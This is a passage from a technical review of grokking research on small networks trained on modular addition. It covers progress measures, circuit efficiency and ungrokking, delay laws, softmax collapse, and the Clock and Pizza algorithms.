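To compute either measure at epoch 2,000, Nanda and colleagues needed the key frequencies of the finished network at epoch 40,000. Networks trained from different seeds learn different key frequencies, so they had to analyze each finished network before they could compute the measures for earlier epochs.

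They describe a variant that computes excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest value. The resulting curves looked broadly similar. An experimenter could use this variant during training without knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, but would still have to know that the network will solve the task with waves. If nobody has worked out the algorithm for a task, neither restricted nor excluded loss can be computed, because nobody knows which components to keep or remove.

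The measures also do not predict when the jump will come. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general threshold at which the transition must happen, and they describe their measures as specific to small networks on one algorithmic task. This problem extends beyond modular addition. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all evidence for internal early-warning signs is retrospective, because researchers first study the finished mechanism and then trace it back through saved checkpoints.

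### Are the waves only a sign of evenly spaced embeddings?

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that existing measures, including those based on Fourier analysis, succeed because they indirectly track something simpler. In their account, weight decay makes the embeddings uniform, and uniform embeddings let the network extend its answers from training pairs to nearby held-out pairs. They propose to measure this directly with the main embedding diff (MED), the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

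$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=0}^{P-1}\left\|\phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\right\|$$

Here $\phi(i)$ is the embedding of i, and $\phi(P)$ means $\phi(0)$. MED is far easier to compute than restricted loss, and it followed the trend of the test loss in one-layer transformers at four moduli from 47 to 379.

But a generalizing network doesn't need to place consecutive numbers close together. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, consecutive numbers are about 45 degrees apart on the circle at frequency 14, and 112, 131, 134 and 166 degrees apart on the other four. Two random points on a circle are 90 degrees apart on average, so this network places consecutive numbers farther apart than chance would on four of its five circles.

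MED also depends on which numbers are consecutive, but the network receives the numbers as unordered symbols. If we rename every number n as 14n modulo 113, addition still works, because 14a + 14b = 14(a + b), and the weights and accuracy stay the same. But MED changes, because different numbers are now consecutive.

MED may fall along with the test loss partly because it is a length, and so depends on the size of the weights. Weight decay shrinks embeddings, and halving every embedding halves MED even if their arrangement stays the same. The theorem offered in support of MED doesn't rule out this explanation, since it shows only that some positive number exceeds MED, which is true of any finite set of embeddings.

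An experiment in the same paper shows that falling MED doesn't guarantee good test accuracy. When Gu and colleagues added transformer layers, MED kept decreasing while test accuracy swung widely. They attribute the swings to deeper networks dividing the embedding space into more and smaller regions.

Their experiments on the choice of training data are more convincing. With P = 97, they kept a square block of the addition table out of the training set. Held-out accuracy peaked at 99.0 percent when the block covered the numbers 0 to 30, and at 57.3 percent when it covered 0 to 60. Accuracy depends on which examples are missing, not only on how many. Distance within the table is a doubtful explanation, though, because renaming the numbers would scatter the same block across the table without changing the task's difficulty.

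The critique also leaves out the evidence from ablations. Excluded loss is measured after removing particular waves from the logits, so a rise in it means that correct answers now depend on those waves. Uniformity cannot establish this because it only measures distances between embeddings.

### Competition between frequencies

Nanda and colleagues measured how the waves grew but could only speculate about why. They suggested that a randomly initialized network already contains weak pieces of many possible circuits, that training strengthens the useful ones, and that the pieces grow faster as they improve together. A paper by He and colleagues derives a version of this explanation for a simpler network.

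Each neuron in He and colleagues' network adds a weight for a to a weight for b, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by an output weight for each answer c. Most of their proofs use squaring instead of ReLU as the function, and an experiment supports this substitution. When they replaced the ReLU in a trained network with x², accuracy stayed perfect, but with x or x³ it fell to about 4 percent, which is chance for P = 23.

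At the start of training, a neuron's weights are a random mixture of all frequencies. At each frequency w, the input weights contain a wave $\alpha\cos(wn+\varphi)$ and the output weights a wave $\beta\cos(wc+\psi)$. Squaring the sum of the input waves for a and b produces, among other terms, $\cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi)$. Multiplying by the output wave then produces

$$\cos\left(w(a+b-c)+D\right),\qquad D = 2\varphi-\psi$$

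This wave peaks at the right answer only when the misalignment D is zero. While the weights are still tiny, every frequency in every neuron changes almost independently of the others, approximately according to

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2P\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = P\alpha^2\cos D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -P\left(4\beta-\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

Under the last equation, D moves toward zero, which means the phases align. He et al. show that alignment requires little growth in β, since a roughly tenfold increase reduces the sine of D by a factor of 1,000. The network can therefore arrange its waves correctly while its logits are still too small to affect the loss much.

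The first two equations produce the competition. Each wave's growth depends on the size of its partner, so a wave that is ahead keeps increasing its lead. Once a frequency is aligned, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size. Under that rule, when a frequency that started at size 1 reaches 100, one that started at 0.9 has reached only about 8. Frequencies with a large starting size and a small misalignment win, and in the formal result the winner is the one with the smallest initial misalignment. Because the winner depends on the random initialization, He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. It would explain why each neuron ends up with a single frequency, and it suggests why different seeds lead to different frequencies.

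These results cover only early training on the complete addition table, and the equations omit weight decay. He and colleagues rely on measurements to describe the pruning that follows memorization, taken from a separate run of a ReLU network trained on 75 percent of the table with P = 23.

The network first memorized the training data. All frequencies in a neuron grew, at different speeds, and produced a distorted version of the Fourier solution that fitted this data. The network gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same output because its neurons add the weights for a and b. It therefore first learned the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, and it correctly answered any held-out pair whose mirror image it had trained on. With this split, about 70 percent of the held-out pairs should have such a mirror image, so only the rest required generalization.

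Then the dominant frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main force, and test accuracy slowly approached 100 percent. This supports the idea that cleanup removes leftover frequencies. However, the overall size of the weights was still growing while test loss fell, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' run it shrank throughout circuit formation and cleanup.

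### Measures that need no knowledge of the circuit

Nobody has a complete circuit to track in a large model, so claims about grokking in language-model pretraining rely on more general measures, such as those based on how a model routes its inputs. Researchers have tried several of these measures on small networks, where they can compare the results with a known algorithm.

The simplest measure is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. It takes little compute, and changing it at the start of training changes the delay before the network generalizes. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found that multiplying the initial weights by a larger factor moved networks smoothly from steady learning to grokking, which began at a factor of about 0.4 for modular addition. But test loss can fall whether the norm is falling or rising, so the norm doesn't reliably indicate whether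 a generalizing circuit is forming, or which one.

Measures of compressibility estimate how short a description of the network could be. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. It can't be computed in general, so researchers use substitutes such as compressed file size, which *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) lists among its measures of simplicity. Compressibility is appealing for modular addition because the rule fits on one line, while storing 3,830 answers between 0 and 112 would take about 26,000 bits if they had no pattern.

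Local complexity is a geometric alternative. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each, and local complexity measures how densely those regions are packed around chosen data points. In Gu and colleagues' account, the network first forms region boundaries around the training examples, and weight decay then moves held-out examples toward training examples with the same label, a movement that local complexity captures. Neither compressibility nor local complexity can identify the algorithm a network has learned, since two different rules may be equally short or divide the space equally finely.

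Information-theoretic measures quantify how much the activations of some neurons reveal about those of others. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) used them to argue that grokking is an emergent phase transition, meaning that it arises from neurons acting together. Such a measure can show that neurons have begun to work as a group, but not whether they are computing sines and cosines or something else.

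The local learning coefficient comes closest to distinguishing mechanisms. It measures how freely the weights can vary near a minimum without raising the loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where λ is the coefficient. With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2+w_2^2$, those settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight is free to vary and λ is 1/2. A solution with a lower coefficient therefore constrains the weights less, which makes it simpler in one sense.

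Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the coefficient for individual attention heads in a two-layer language model. Heads of the same type had similar curves over training. Heads with higher values tended to memorize a larger number of common token sequences, while heads with lower values tended to follow simple algorithms, such as matching brackets. The measurements also led to a previously undocumented circuit, without anyone specifying in advance what kind of head to look for.

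So the coefficient can sort components into groups and show when they diverge, but researchers still have to examine the heads to learn what each group computes. The estimates also take a lot of compute and depend on sampling settings. For a network trained on addition modulo 53, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a grid search over 25 combinations of settings before estimating the coefficient. Researchers have so far applied the head-by-head version only to toy models, and have matched changes in the coefficient to known training events only after those events happened.

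## Experiments and theory on what causes the delay

Restricted and excluded loss show that the Fourier circuit grows for thousands of epochs before held-out accuracy rises. They don't explain why the network memorizes first, or why it later changes its solution when it already answers the training examples correctly. To find out, researchers have varied the training conditions and studied models simple enough to solve on paper.

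### The cost of a circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training reduces when it includes weight decay:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $L_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary training loss, θ stands for all the weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even at perfect training accuracy, larger logits lower the first term because they give the right answers more probability. But larger logits usually need larger weights, which raise the second term. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, shifting strength to it can shrink the weights without changing the training logits. This lowers the total loss, so gradient descent can drive the shift even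 when every training answer is already correct.

In this account, the exchange produces grokking only if the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but is learned more slowly, so that the memorizing circuit forms first.

Varma and colleagues used a small simulation to check that these ingredients are sufficient. They replaced each circuit with a fixed lookup table and let training adjust only how strongly each table contributed to the logits. Both tables are right on the training examples, but only the generalizing table is right on held-out examples, where the other gives wrong answers with high confidence. Each table's strength is the product of two trainable numbers, and starting one of them at a small value makes the product grow more slowly. With the values they chose, the generalizing table's strength at first grows 40,000 times more slowly than the other's.

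| Weight norm at equal output, generalizing vs. memorizing | Generalizing table learned | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 vs. 2 | Slowly | Falls late |
| 4 vs. 2 | Slowly | Never falls |
| 1 vs. 2 | At the same speed | Falls at once |

In the first case the memorizing table never disappears completely, because the mixture that produces any given training logit with the lowest penalty still includes it, at one-eighth the strength of the generalizing table.

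The simulation has each circuit's efficiency and growth speed built in, so it can't show that circuits in real networks have these properties. For modular addition, the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues support the claim that the generalizing circuit grows slowly, but the claim about efficiency needed new experiments.

### The dataset size at which the two circuits balance

A memorizing circuit has to store more information for nearly every example added to the training set, while a circuit that computes the rule can already answer the new example. The weight norm needed to memorize should therefore rise with the size of the training set, while the norm needed to compute the rule stays constant. At some critical size, the two should be equal. With a smaller training set, weight decay favors memorization.

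To measure the memorizing and generalizing circuits separately, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one kind. They used the one-layer transformer and the modulus of 113 from Nanda and colleagues' main experiment. To produce pure memorization, they gave every training pair a random answer, so there was no rule to learn. To produce pure generalization, they trained on large parts of the real addition table and kept only the networks in which more than 95 percent of the logits' norm came from waves of a + b − c. They varied the size of the training set and the strength of weight decay.

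At a fixed logit size, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm as the training set grew, and the generalizing networks did not. The results varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than the generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets of key frequencies require a smaller norm than others.

Memorizing random answers is an imperfect stand-in for memorizing real sums. Since a + b = b + a, a network can store one answer for both orders of a real pair, but with random answers it has to store one for each order. The experiment may therefore overstate what a network needs to memorize the real table, though that requirement should still grow with the number of pairs.

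### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If memorizing a small enough training set takes less weight norm than generalizing, a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing when it continues training on such a set. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from near 100 percent to near zero, while training accuracy remained perfect.

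Networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Here the new training set contained only some of the old examples. The theory also predicts, less obviously, that the strength of weight decay shouldn't move the threshold, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. As predicted, the accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided. The researchers repeated the test on nine other tasks, and in most of them the threshold again didn't depend on the strength of weight decay.

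Near the critical size, a network might show semi-grokking, in which it settles on a mixture of the two circuits and reaches only middling test accuracy long after it has fitted the training data. Semi-grokking was hard to find because networks take much longer to grok on small training sets and the critical size differs from seed to seed. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end, including one that settled at 83 percent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully. A run with 1,532 examples reached about 55 percent after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100 percent as its weight norm suddenly dropped.

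Ungrokking is better evidence for the theory than semi-grokking. The theory required a sharp threshold in dataset size that does not depend on the strength of weight decay, and the experiment could easily have failed to find one. Semi-grokking was only one of two outcomes the theory allowed; the other was that a single circuit would dominate. However, the critical size is less definite than the theory suggests. Networks that started from a grokked solution reached about 70 percent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

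Varma and colleagues' account also leaves the delay partly unexplained. It assumes that the generalizing circuit grows slowly, and they list the cause of that slowness as an open question. The account doesn't cover grokking without weight decay either, which occurred in Power and colleagues' division run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has some other tendency to favor efficient circuits, but they didn't test this.

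### Limited data

The five-digit addition runs showed that limited data can turn a phase change into grokking. Nanda and colleagues found the same in two other tasks, which help separate the delay from the suddenness of learning.

In one task, a random sequence of tokens contains a stretch that occurs twice, and the network has to predict the second occurrence. A two-layer transformer without MLPs learned this suddenly as it formed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In the other task, the network sees numbers from 0 to 19, exactly one of which is 10 or more, and has to output that number. Ten simple rules, called skip trigrams, are enough to do this. Each rule links one number to one output, and the network learned all ten in a single sharp drop in loss. Both improvements came without a delay because each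 training step used new data.

Some circuits form abruptly even when memorization is useless, so a sudden gain in performance doesn't require a network to replace a memorizing solution. Limited data causes the delay, because the network can then fit its training set before the circuit has formed.

More data can also remove the delay in modular addition. With a modulus of 401, 30 percent of the table is about 48,000 pairs, and the networks generalized immediately at every weight decay that Nanda and colleagues tried. With a modulus of 53, 30 percent is only about 840 pairs, and the networks never generalized at the usual weight decay of 1 but did grok at 5. Nanda and colleagues took this as a sign that a small table can be memorized with small weights, so stronger decay is needed to favor the rule. This conflicts with the prediction that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which circuit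 wins. Weaker decay also slows grokking, so the conflict would disappear if the networks with weaker decay only needed more training, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

The kind of penalty also matters. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, none of their networks grokked. That penalty favors a few nonzero weights, whereas weight decay favors many small ones. The researchers suggest that the Fourier circuit needs its computation spread over many neurons. If so, the circuit incurs a low penalty only under a particular measure of weight size.

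### Initial weights and fixed features

Other explanations of the delay don't mention circuits at all. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) starts from the overall size of the weights. As Varma and colleagues summarize it, a network that starts with very large weights memorizes quickly, but generalizes only after weight decay has brought its norm down to a favorable range. If the norm starts at $w_0$ and that range begins at $w_c$, shrinkage alone takes about

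$$t \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

steps, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. At the usual settings (0.001 and 1), a norm ten times too large adds about 2,300 steps. The key result was that large initial weights produced grokking on tasks with no algorithm to learn, where it doesn't normally appear. Varma and colleagues regard this as compatible with their account, with large weights supplying the slow learning. They expect the slowness in modular arithmetic to have some other cause.

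Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) attribute the delay to a change from "lazy" to "rich" training. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves almost like its linear approximation around the starting point $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradients in this formula act as fixed features of the input, and training only sets how much each one counts, which can be enough to fit the training set. If the fixed features suit the task badly, the network generalizes only later, when its weights have moved far enough to change the features, which is called rich training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) lists three factors that Kumar and colleagues found to control the timing: the scale of the network's output, how well the initial features match the task, and the amount of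 data. When the output is multiplied by a large factor, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data, so the features hardly change. Kumar and colleagues showed the effect in a two-layer network that learned a polynomial by plain gradient descent, without weight decay.

### Rounding errors in the softmax

Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that the arithmetic of the computer can stop a network from grokking. Suppose the right answer leads a single wrong answer by x logits. The loss is then

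$$\ln(1+e^{-x})$$

Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven significant decimal digits. Once x exceeds about 17, $e^{-x}$ is so small that $1+e^{-x}$ rounds to exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and the gradient that would raise the right answer's logit vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" argues that after a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits without changing any answer, which delays generalization. Without weight decay to limit them, the logits grow until rounding errors in the softmax stop the network from learning. The main evidence is that networks grokked without weight decay or other regularization when the softmax was replaced with a function that avoids these errors.

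A run without weight decay may therefore fail to grok for either of two reasons. The usual explanation is that it had no pressure toward the more efficient circuit, but rounding errors may instead have stopped it from learning at all. The two cases would look alike on a plot of test accuracy.

### The same delay in linear models

Two papers from 2026 derive the delay in models with no hidden circuit to discover. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) study a classifier that assigns one of two classes by the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. They train it by gradient descent without weight decay, on data that a boundary through the origin separates with a gap on either side, so the correct bias $b$ is zero.

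Each update changes the bias by

$$b(t+1)-b(t) = \eta\left(A^{+}e^{-b}-A^{-}e^{b}\right)$$

where $A^{+}$ and $A^{-}$ add up contributions from the training points of the two classes. A point's contribution shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary and with the size of w. Early in training every point counts, and if the classes are balanced, the two sums are similar and the bias stays near zero. As w grows, only the points nearest the boundary, the support vectors, still matter. If one class has many more of them, they push the bias away from zero, and the boundary moves off its correct position. It can still separate the training points, because of the gap, while it misclassifies new points that fall closer to the true boundary.

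The boundary's distance from the origin is $|b|/\|w\|$. The bias levels off while $\|w\|$ keeps growing, so the boundary eventually moves back toward the origin. This return is slow, which causes the delay, because $\|w\|$ grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Once the bias has settled, halving the remaining distance requires roughly squaring the step count, for example from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000. Vedantam and colleagues also report the predicted behavior of the bias in a deep network with one output neuron, trained on images of handwritten digits.

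Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, use a model in which the useful and useless parts of the input are known in advance. One "core" feature equals the label (+1 or −1) times a small number ε. The other d features, z, are random noise. The model computes

$$f(x) = uv\,x^{(1)} + z\cdot w$$

so its output is linear in the input, but training has to learn the core feature's coefficient as a product of two numbers. In n training examples, some noise features match the labels by chance, and w adjusts quickly to exploit these matches. The core contribution θ = εuv grows slowly, because ε makes the gradients on u and v small. Test accuracy depends only on the balance between the two:

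$$\text{test accuracy} = \Phi\left(\theta/\|w\|\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To reach 95 percent, θ has to be about 1.64 times the norm of the noise weights.

Learning the core takes time of order 1/(εq), where q is the share of the labels' variation that the noise features can't fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1, so for ε = 0.01 the core takes about 1,000 units of time, while the noise weights can settle in a few units. This delay doesn't depend on weight decay. Weight decay of λ reduces the final value of θ to 1 − λ/(εq), or to zero if λ is at least εq. In this example εq is 0.001, and Gning and Dohmatob found no grokking in their experiments with λ = 0.001. In the modular-addition networks, by contrast, weight decay normally causes grokking.

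The model's test accuracy can rise late for another reason. When the number of noise features nearly equals the number of examples (395 and 400 in one experiment), some combinations of noise weights take very long to settle. The model may then have learned the core feature almost completely while leftover noise still causes errors on new examples. A plot of training and test accuracy would show a plateau and a rise in either case.

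### Model size and the race to memorize

The size of a network affects both how fast it memorizes and how fast it generalizes. Song and Ye measured the two speeds separately in two-layer transformers with one attention head and widths from 10 to 1,000, trained on half the table for division modulo a prime p. The generalization time was the number of epochs until held-out accuracy reached 99 percent. To measure memorization time, they trained the same network on the same number of examples with random labels until training accuracy reached 99 percent.

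A network large enough to memorize its training set may still generalize without delay. Song and Ye estimated that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half the division table for p = 113 would contain about 43,000 bits if its answers had no pattern, so memorizing it should take about 55,000 parameters. Somewhat larger networks still showed no delay, because they learned the rule faster than they could memorize the answers.

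Larger networks memorized and generalized faster, and over much of the range memorization time fell more steeply than generalization time. Delays began to appear consistently near the size at which the two times became equal. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the observed size was typically about 32 percent smaller than predicted. Song and Ye count grokking as consistent when all ten seeds show any positive delay, so the delay at the observed size may be short.

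They summarize the measurements with two fitted formulas for a network with P parameters:

$$T_{\text{gen}} = A\,p^{a}P^{-b}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = B\,e^{\gamma f}$$

Here f is the fraction of the network's estimated capacity that the training set would fill, with b ≈ 1.11 and γ ≈ 15.5. At f = 0.5, doubling the network's size cuts the fitted memorization time by a factor of about 48 and the generalization time by a factor of only 2.2. At f = 0.1, doubling cuts both times by a factor of about 2.2, and in still larger networks it shortens generalization time by a larger factor than memorization time. Under these formulas, grokking can therefore occur only within a range of network sizes.

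That range narrows as p grows, because larger tables take longer to memorize. By the formulas, it disappears at about p = 168, and above that no size should grok consistently. Song and Ye tested larger primes and found five cases of consistent grokking across 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199, so the predicted trend was right but the boundary was only approximate. The trend also fits the immediate generalization that Nanda and colleagues saw at 401, in a different transformer trained on a smaller share of the table.

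The size at which delays begin also shifted with weight decay, learning rate, the fraction of data used for training and the arithmetic operation, so the prediction must be recalibrated for each set-up. Tests with different depths and initial weights were inconclusive. The memorization time comes from training on random labels, as in the work of Varma and colleagues, and has the same weakness as a measure of how networks memorize real arithmetic.

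### A law for the length of the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for how long the delay lasts when training includes weight decay:

$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\left(\frac{1}{r}\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}\right)$$

The two norms are those of the weights after memorization and after grokking, r is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks, and Θ means the relation holds up to a constant factor. The reasoning resembles that of *Omnigrok*. Once the network has fitted its training data, the gradient is small, and weight decay shrinks the weights exponentially until they reach the size at which the network generalizes.

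Truong and colleagues tested the law in 293 runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity, a task in which the label depends on a few of many bits. They report that the delay was nearly inversely proportional to weight decay (R² = 0.97) and to learning rate (R² = 0.92). In the sparse parity runs, where the weights ended larger than they were at memorization, there was no delay, as the law predicts. A method that predicts, at the moment of memorization, how long the delay will be was off by an average of 34.6 percent across 60 seeds.

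The theory behind the law is less secure than it appears from these figures. The derivation treats the network as nearly linear in its weights. A sufficient condition for this approximation requires a width far above 2,000, but the tested transformer had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues argue that the norm's nearly perfect exponential decline justifies the approximation anyway, but they misread the rate of that decline. They compare the measured rate of 0.14 percent per step with an expected 0.1 percent and conclude that the optimizer speeds up the shrinkage. Weight decay alone shrinks the weights by 0.1 percent per step, and therefore the squared norm by 0.2 percent. The measured rate is slower than that, so the gradient must still be maintaining some of the weights.

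The law also explains differences between settings better than differences between individual runs. In ten runs that differed only in their random seed, the formula gave an average delay of 1,251 steps and the observed average was 1,000, but the formula's values had almost no correlation with the observed delays (about 0.02). The recorded times are multiples of 200 steps, which limits this comparison. The modular-addition run by He and colleagues is also difficult for the law to explain, because the weights were still growing while test loss fell.

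### Telling the causes apart

These explanations overlap. Large initial weights may be one reason that a generalizing circuit starts slowly, and Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the lazy-to-rich transition may reflect the same separation between fast and slow learning as their model. But they imply different things about what would happen if an experimenter changed the training:

| Proposed cause | Change to make | Expected result |
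| --- | --- | --- |
| A cheaper, slower circuit | Continue training a grokked network on very few examples | Held-out accuracy collapses |
| Large initial weights | Start with smaller weights | Shorter delay |
| Late feature learning | Scale the output down | Shorter delay |
| Softmax collapse | Use a numerically stable replacement | Grokking without weight decay |
| Unequal numbers of support vectors | Balance the points nearest the boundary | Little or no delay |

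A late rise in held-out accuracy fits every row, so the curve alone can't identify the mechanism.

Explaining a delay doesn't always require reverse engineering. In the linear classifier of Vedantam and colleagues, the equations for the weights and bias account for the whole delay. Even in transformers, the ungrokking threshold shows up in test accuracy and can be found without knowing about key frequencies. But such experiments can't identify the computation that the network adopts. Varma and colleagues had to borrow the Fourier analysis to confirm which networks contained only the generalizing circuit. They had no comparable description of memorization, so they attributed to it whatever the waves did not account for.

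The experiments also require retraining the network under different conditions, sometimes hundreds of times, which is practical for a one-layer transformer but not for a large language model.

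## Networks that solve modular addition in different ways

Varma and colleagues recognized generalizing networks by the waves of a + b − c in their logits, but a network can produce these waves in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two methods among networks with perfect accuracy. They call Fourier multiplication the Clock algorithm, because it adds angles the way a clock hand does, and the other method the Pizza algorithm.

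They trained on 80 percent of the addition table to save time, so their networks are evidence about which solutions networks learn, not about the delay. They studied two networks closely. Model B is a standard transformer, and they identify its method as the Clock. Model A has constant attention, which gives every position the same weight for every input. Its attention layer can therefore add the embeddings of a and b but can't multiply a wave in a by a wave in b. Model A learned the Pizza algorithm. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels, but all the measurements identify Model A as the Pizza network.)

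### The midpoint and its slice

Both algorithms begin by placing a and b on a circle. The Clock multiplies their coordinates to get the angle of the sum. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The part in brackets is a direction at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front determines how far the midpoint lies from the center and on which side.

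On a 12-hour clock face, each number is 30 degrees from the next. The numbers 3 and 5 are at 90 and 150 degrees, so their midpoint is in the direction of 120 degrees, at 0.87 of the radius. For 10 + 10, which is also 8 modulo 12, the midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 300 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 8 modulo 12 lie on this same line through the center. Each answer has its own line, and the points closer to that line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the disc. To add two numbers, the network has to determine which pair of slices contains their midpoint.

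The two slices of a pair have to give the same answer, so the network needs an operation that ignores the sign of the midpoint's coordinates. Absolute value does this, and two ReLU neurons can compute it, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Absolute values can also double the angle, which turns half the angle of the sum into the whole angle:

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$$

The two sides never differ by more than about 0.17. Trained networks use more neurons and get a closer fit. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues read the weights of the 44 neurons that handle one circle and found that their combined output closely followed a cosine of the doubled angle. This account of the ReLU step is more detailed than the one Nanda and colleagues gave for their network.

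At one frequency, the logits for answer c are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Both formulas are highest at the right answer. The Pizza formula has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the center, so the network's confidence depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle.

### Opposite numbers

The Pizza algorithm fails when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 is at 30 degrees and 7 is at 210 degrees, so their midpoint is the center. The factor is |cos(−90°)| = 0, and all 12 answers get a logit of zero. The midpoints of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9 are also at the center, although these pairs have different sums. The Clock avoids this problem by adding 30 and 210 degrees to get 240, the angle of 8.

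Networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so the right answer still gets a clear signal. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in Model A's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent when they kept three.

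The experiments used modulus 59, which is odd, so no two numbers were exactly opposite on a circle. With modulus 12, the numbers 1 and 7 are opposite, and adding more circles of the same kind wouldn't let the network solve 1 + 7. At odd frequencies the factor is still zero, and at even frequencies the correct answer, 8, gets the same logit as 2.

Model A had also learned a different kind of circle that does handle such pairs, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. It has twice the frequency of the circle it accompanies, so numbers that were opposite now coincide. On the clock face, doubling the frequency puts both 1 and 7 at 60 degrees, so their midpoint is there too. The network gives each answer a higher score the further its angle on the original circle is from the angle of this midpoint. The correct answer, 8, is at 240 degrees, directly opposite the midpoint, so it gets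 the highest score.

These extra circles mattered more early in training. In one run with constant attention, removing an accompanying circle at epoch 600 lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. In the finished Model A, removing all three lowered it only from 100 to 99.7 percent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network forms these circles because they compensate for the weaknesses of the main ones, and that weight decay later prunes them.

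### Tests that separate the two algorithms

Since both networks have perfect accuracy, Zhong and colleagues needed measurements other than accuracy to distinguish them.

Gradient symmetry measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The score is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients are the same. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other, so the gradients generally differ.

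Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit of the right answer depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs (a, b) with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. The score is 0 if a − b fully determines the logit.

The third test isolates one circle in Model A's embedding and measures how much of the variance in the logits each formula explains.

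| Test | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Variance explained by the Clock formula | about 75% | Not reported |
| Variance explained by the Pizza formula | about 99% | Not reported |

Gradient symmetry is the weakest evidence that Model A uses the Pizza algorithm. Constant attention makes the gradients nearly symmetric anyway, because the MLP receives little besides the sum of the embeddings. Zhong and colleagues use this test to rule out the Clock and treat distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of the Pizza.

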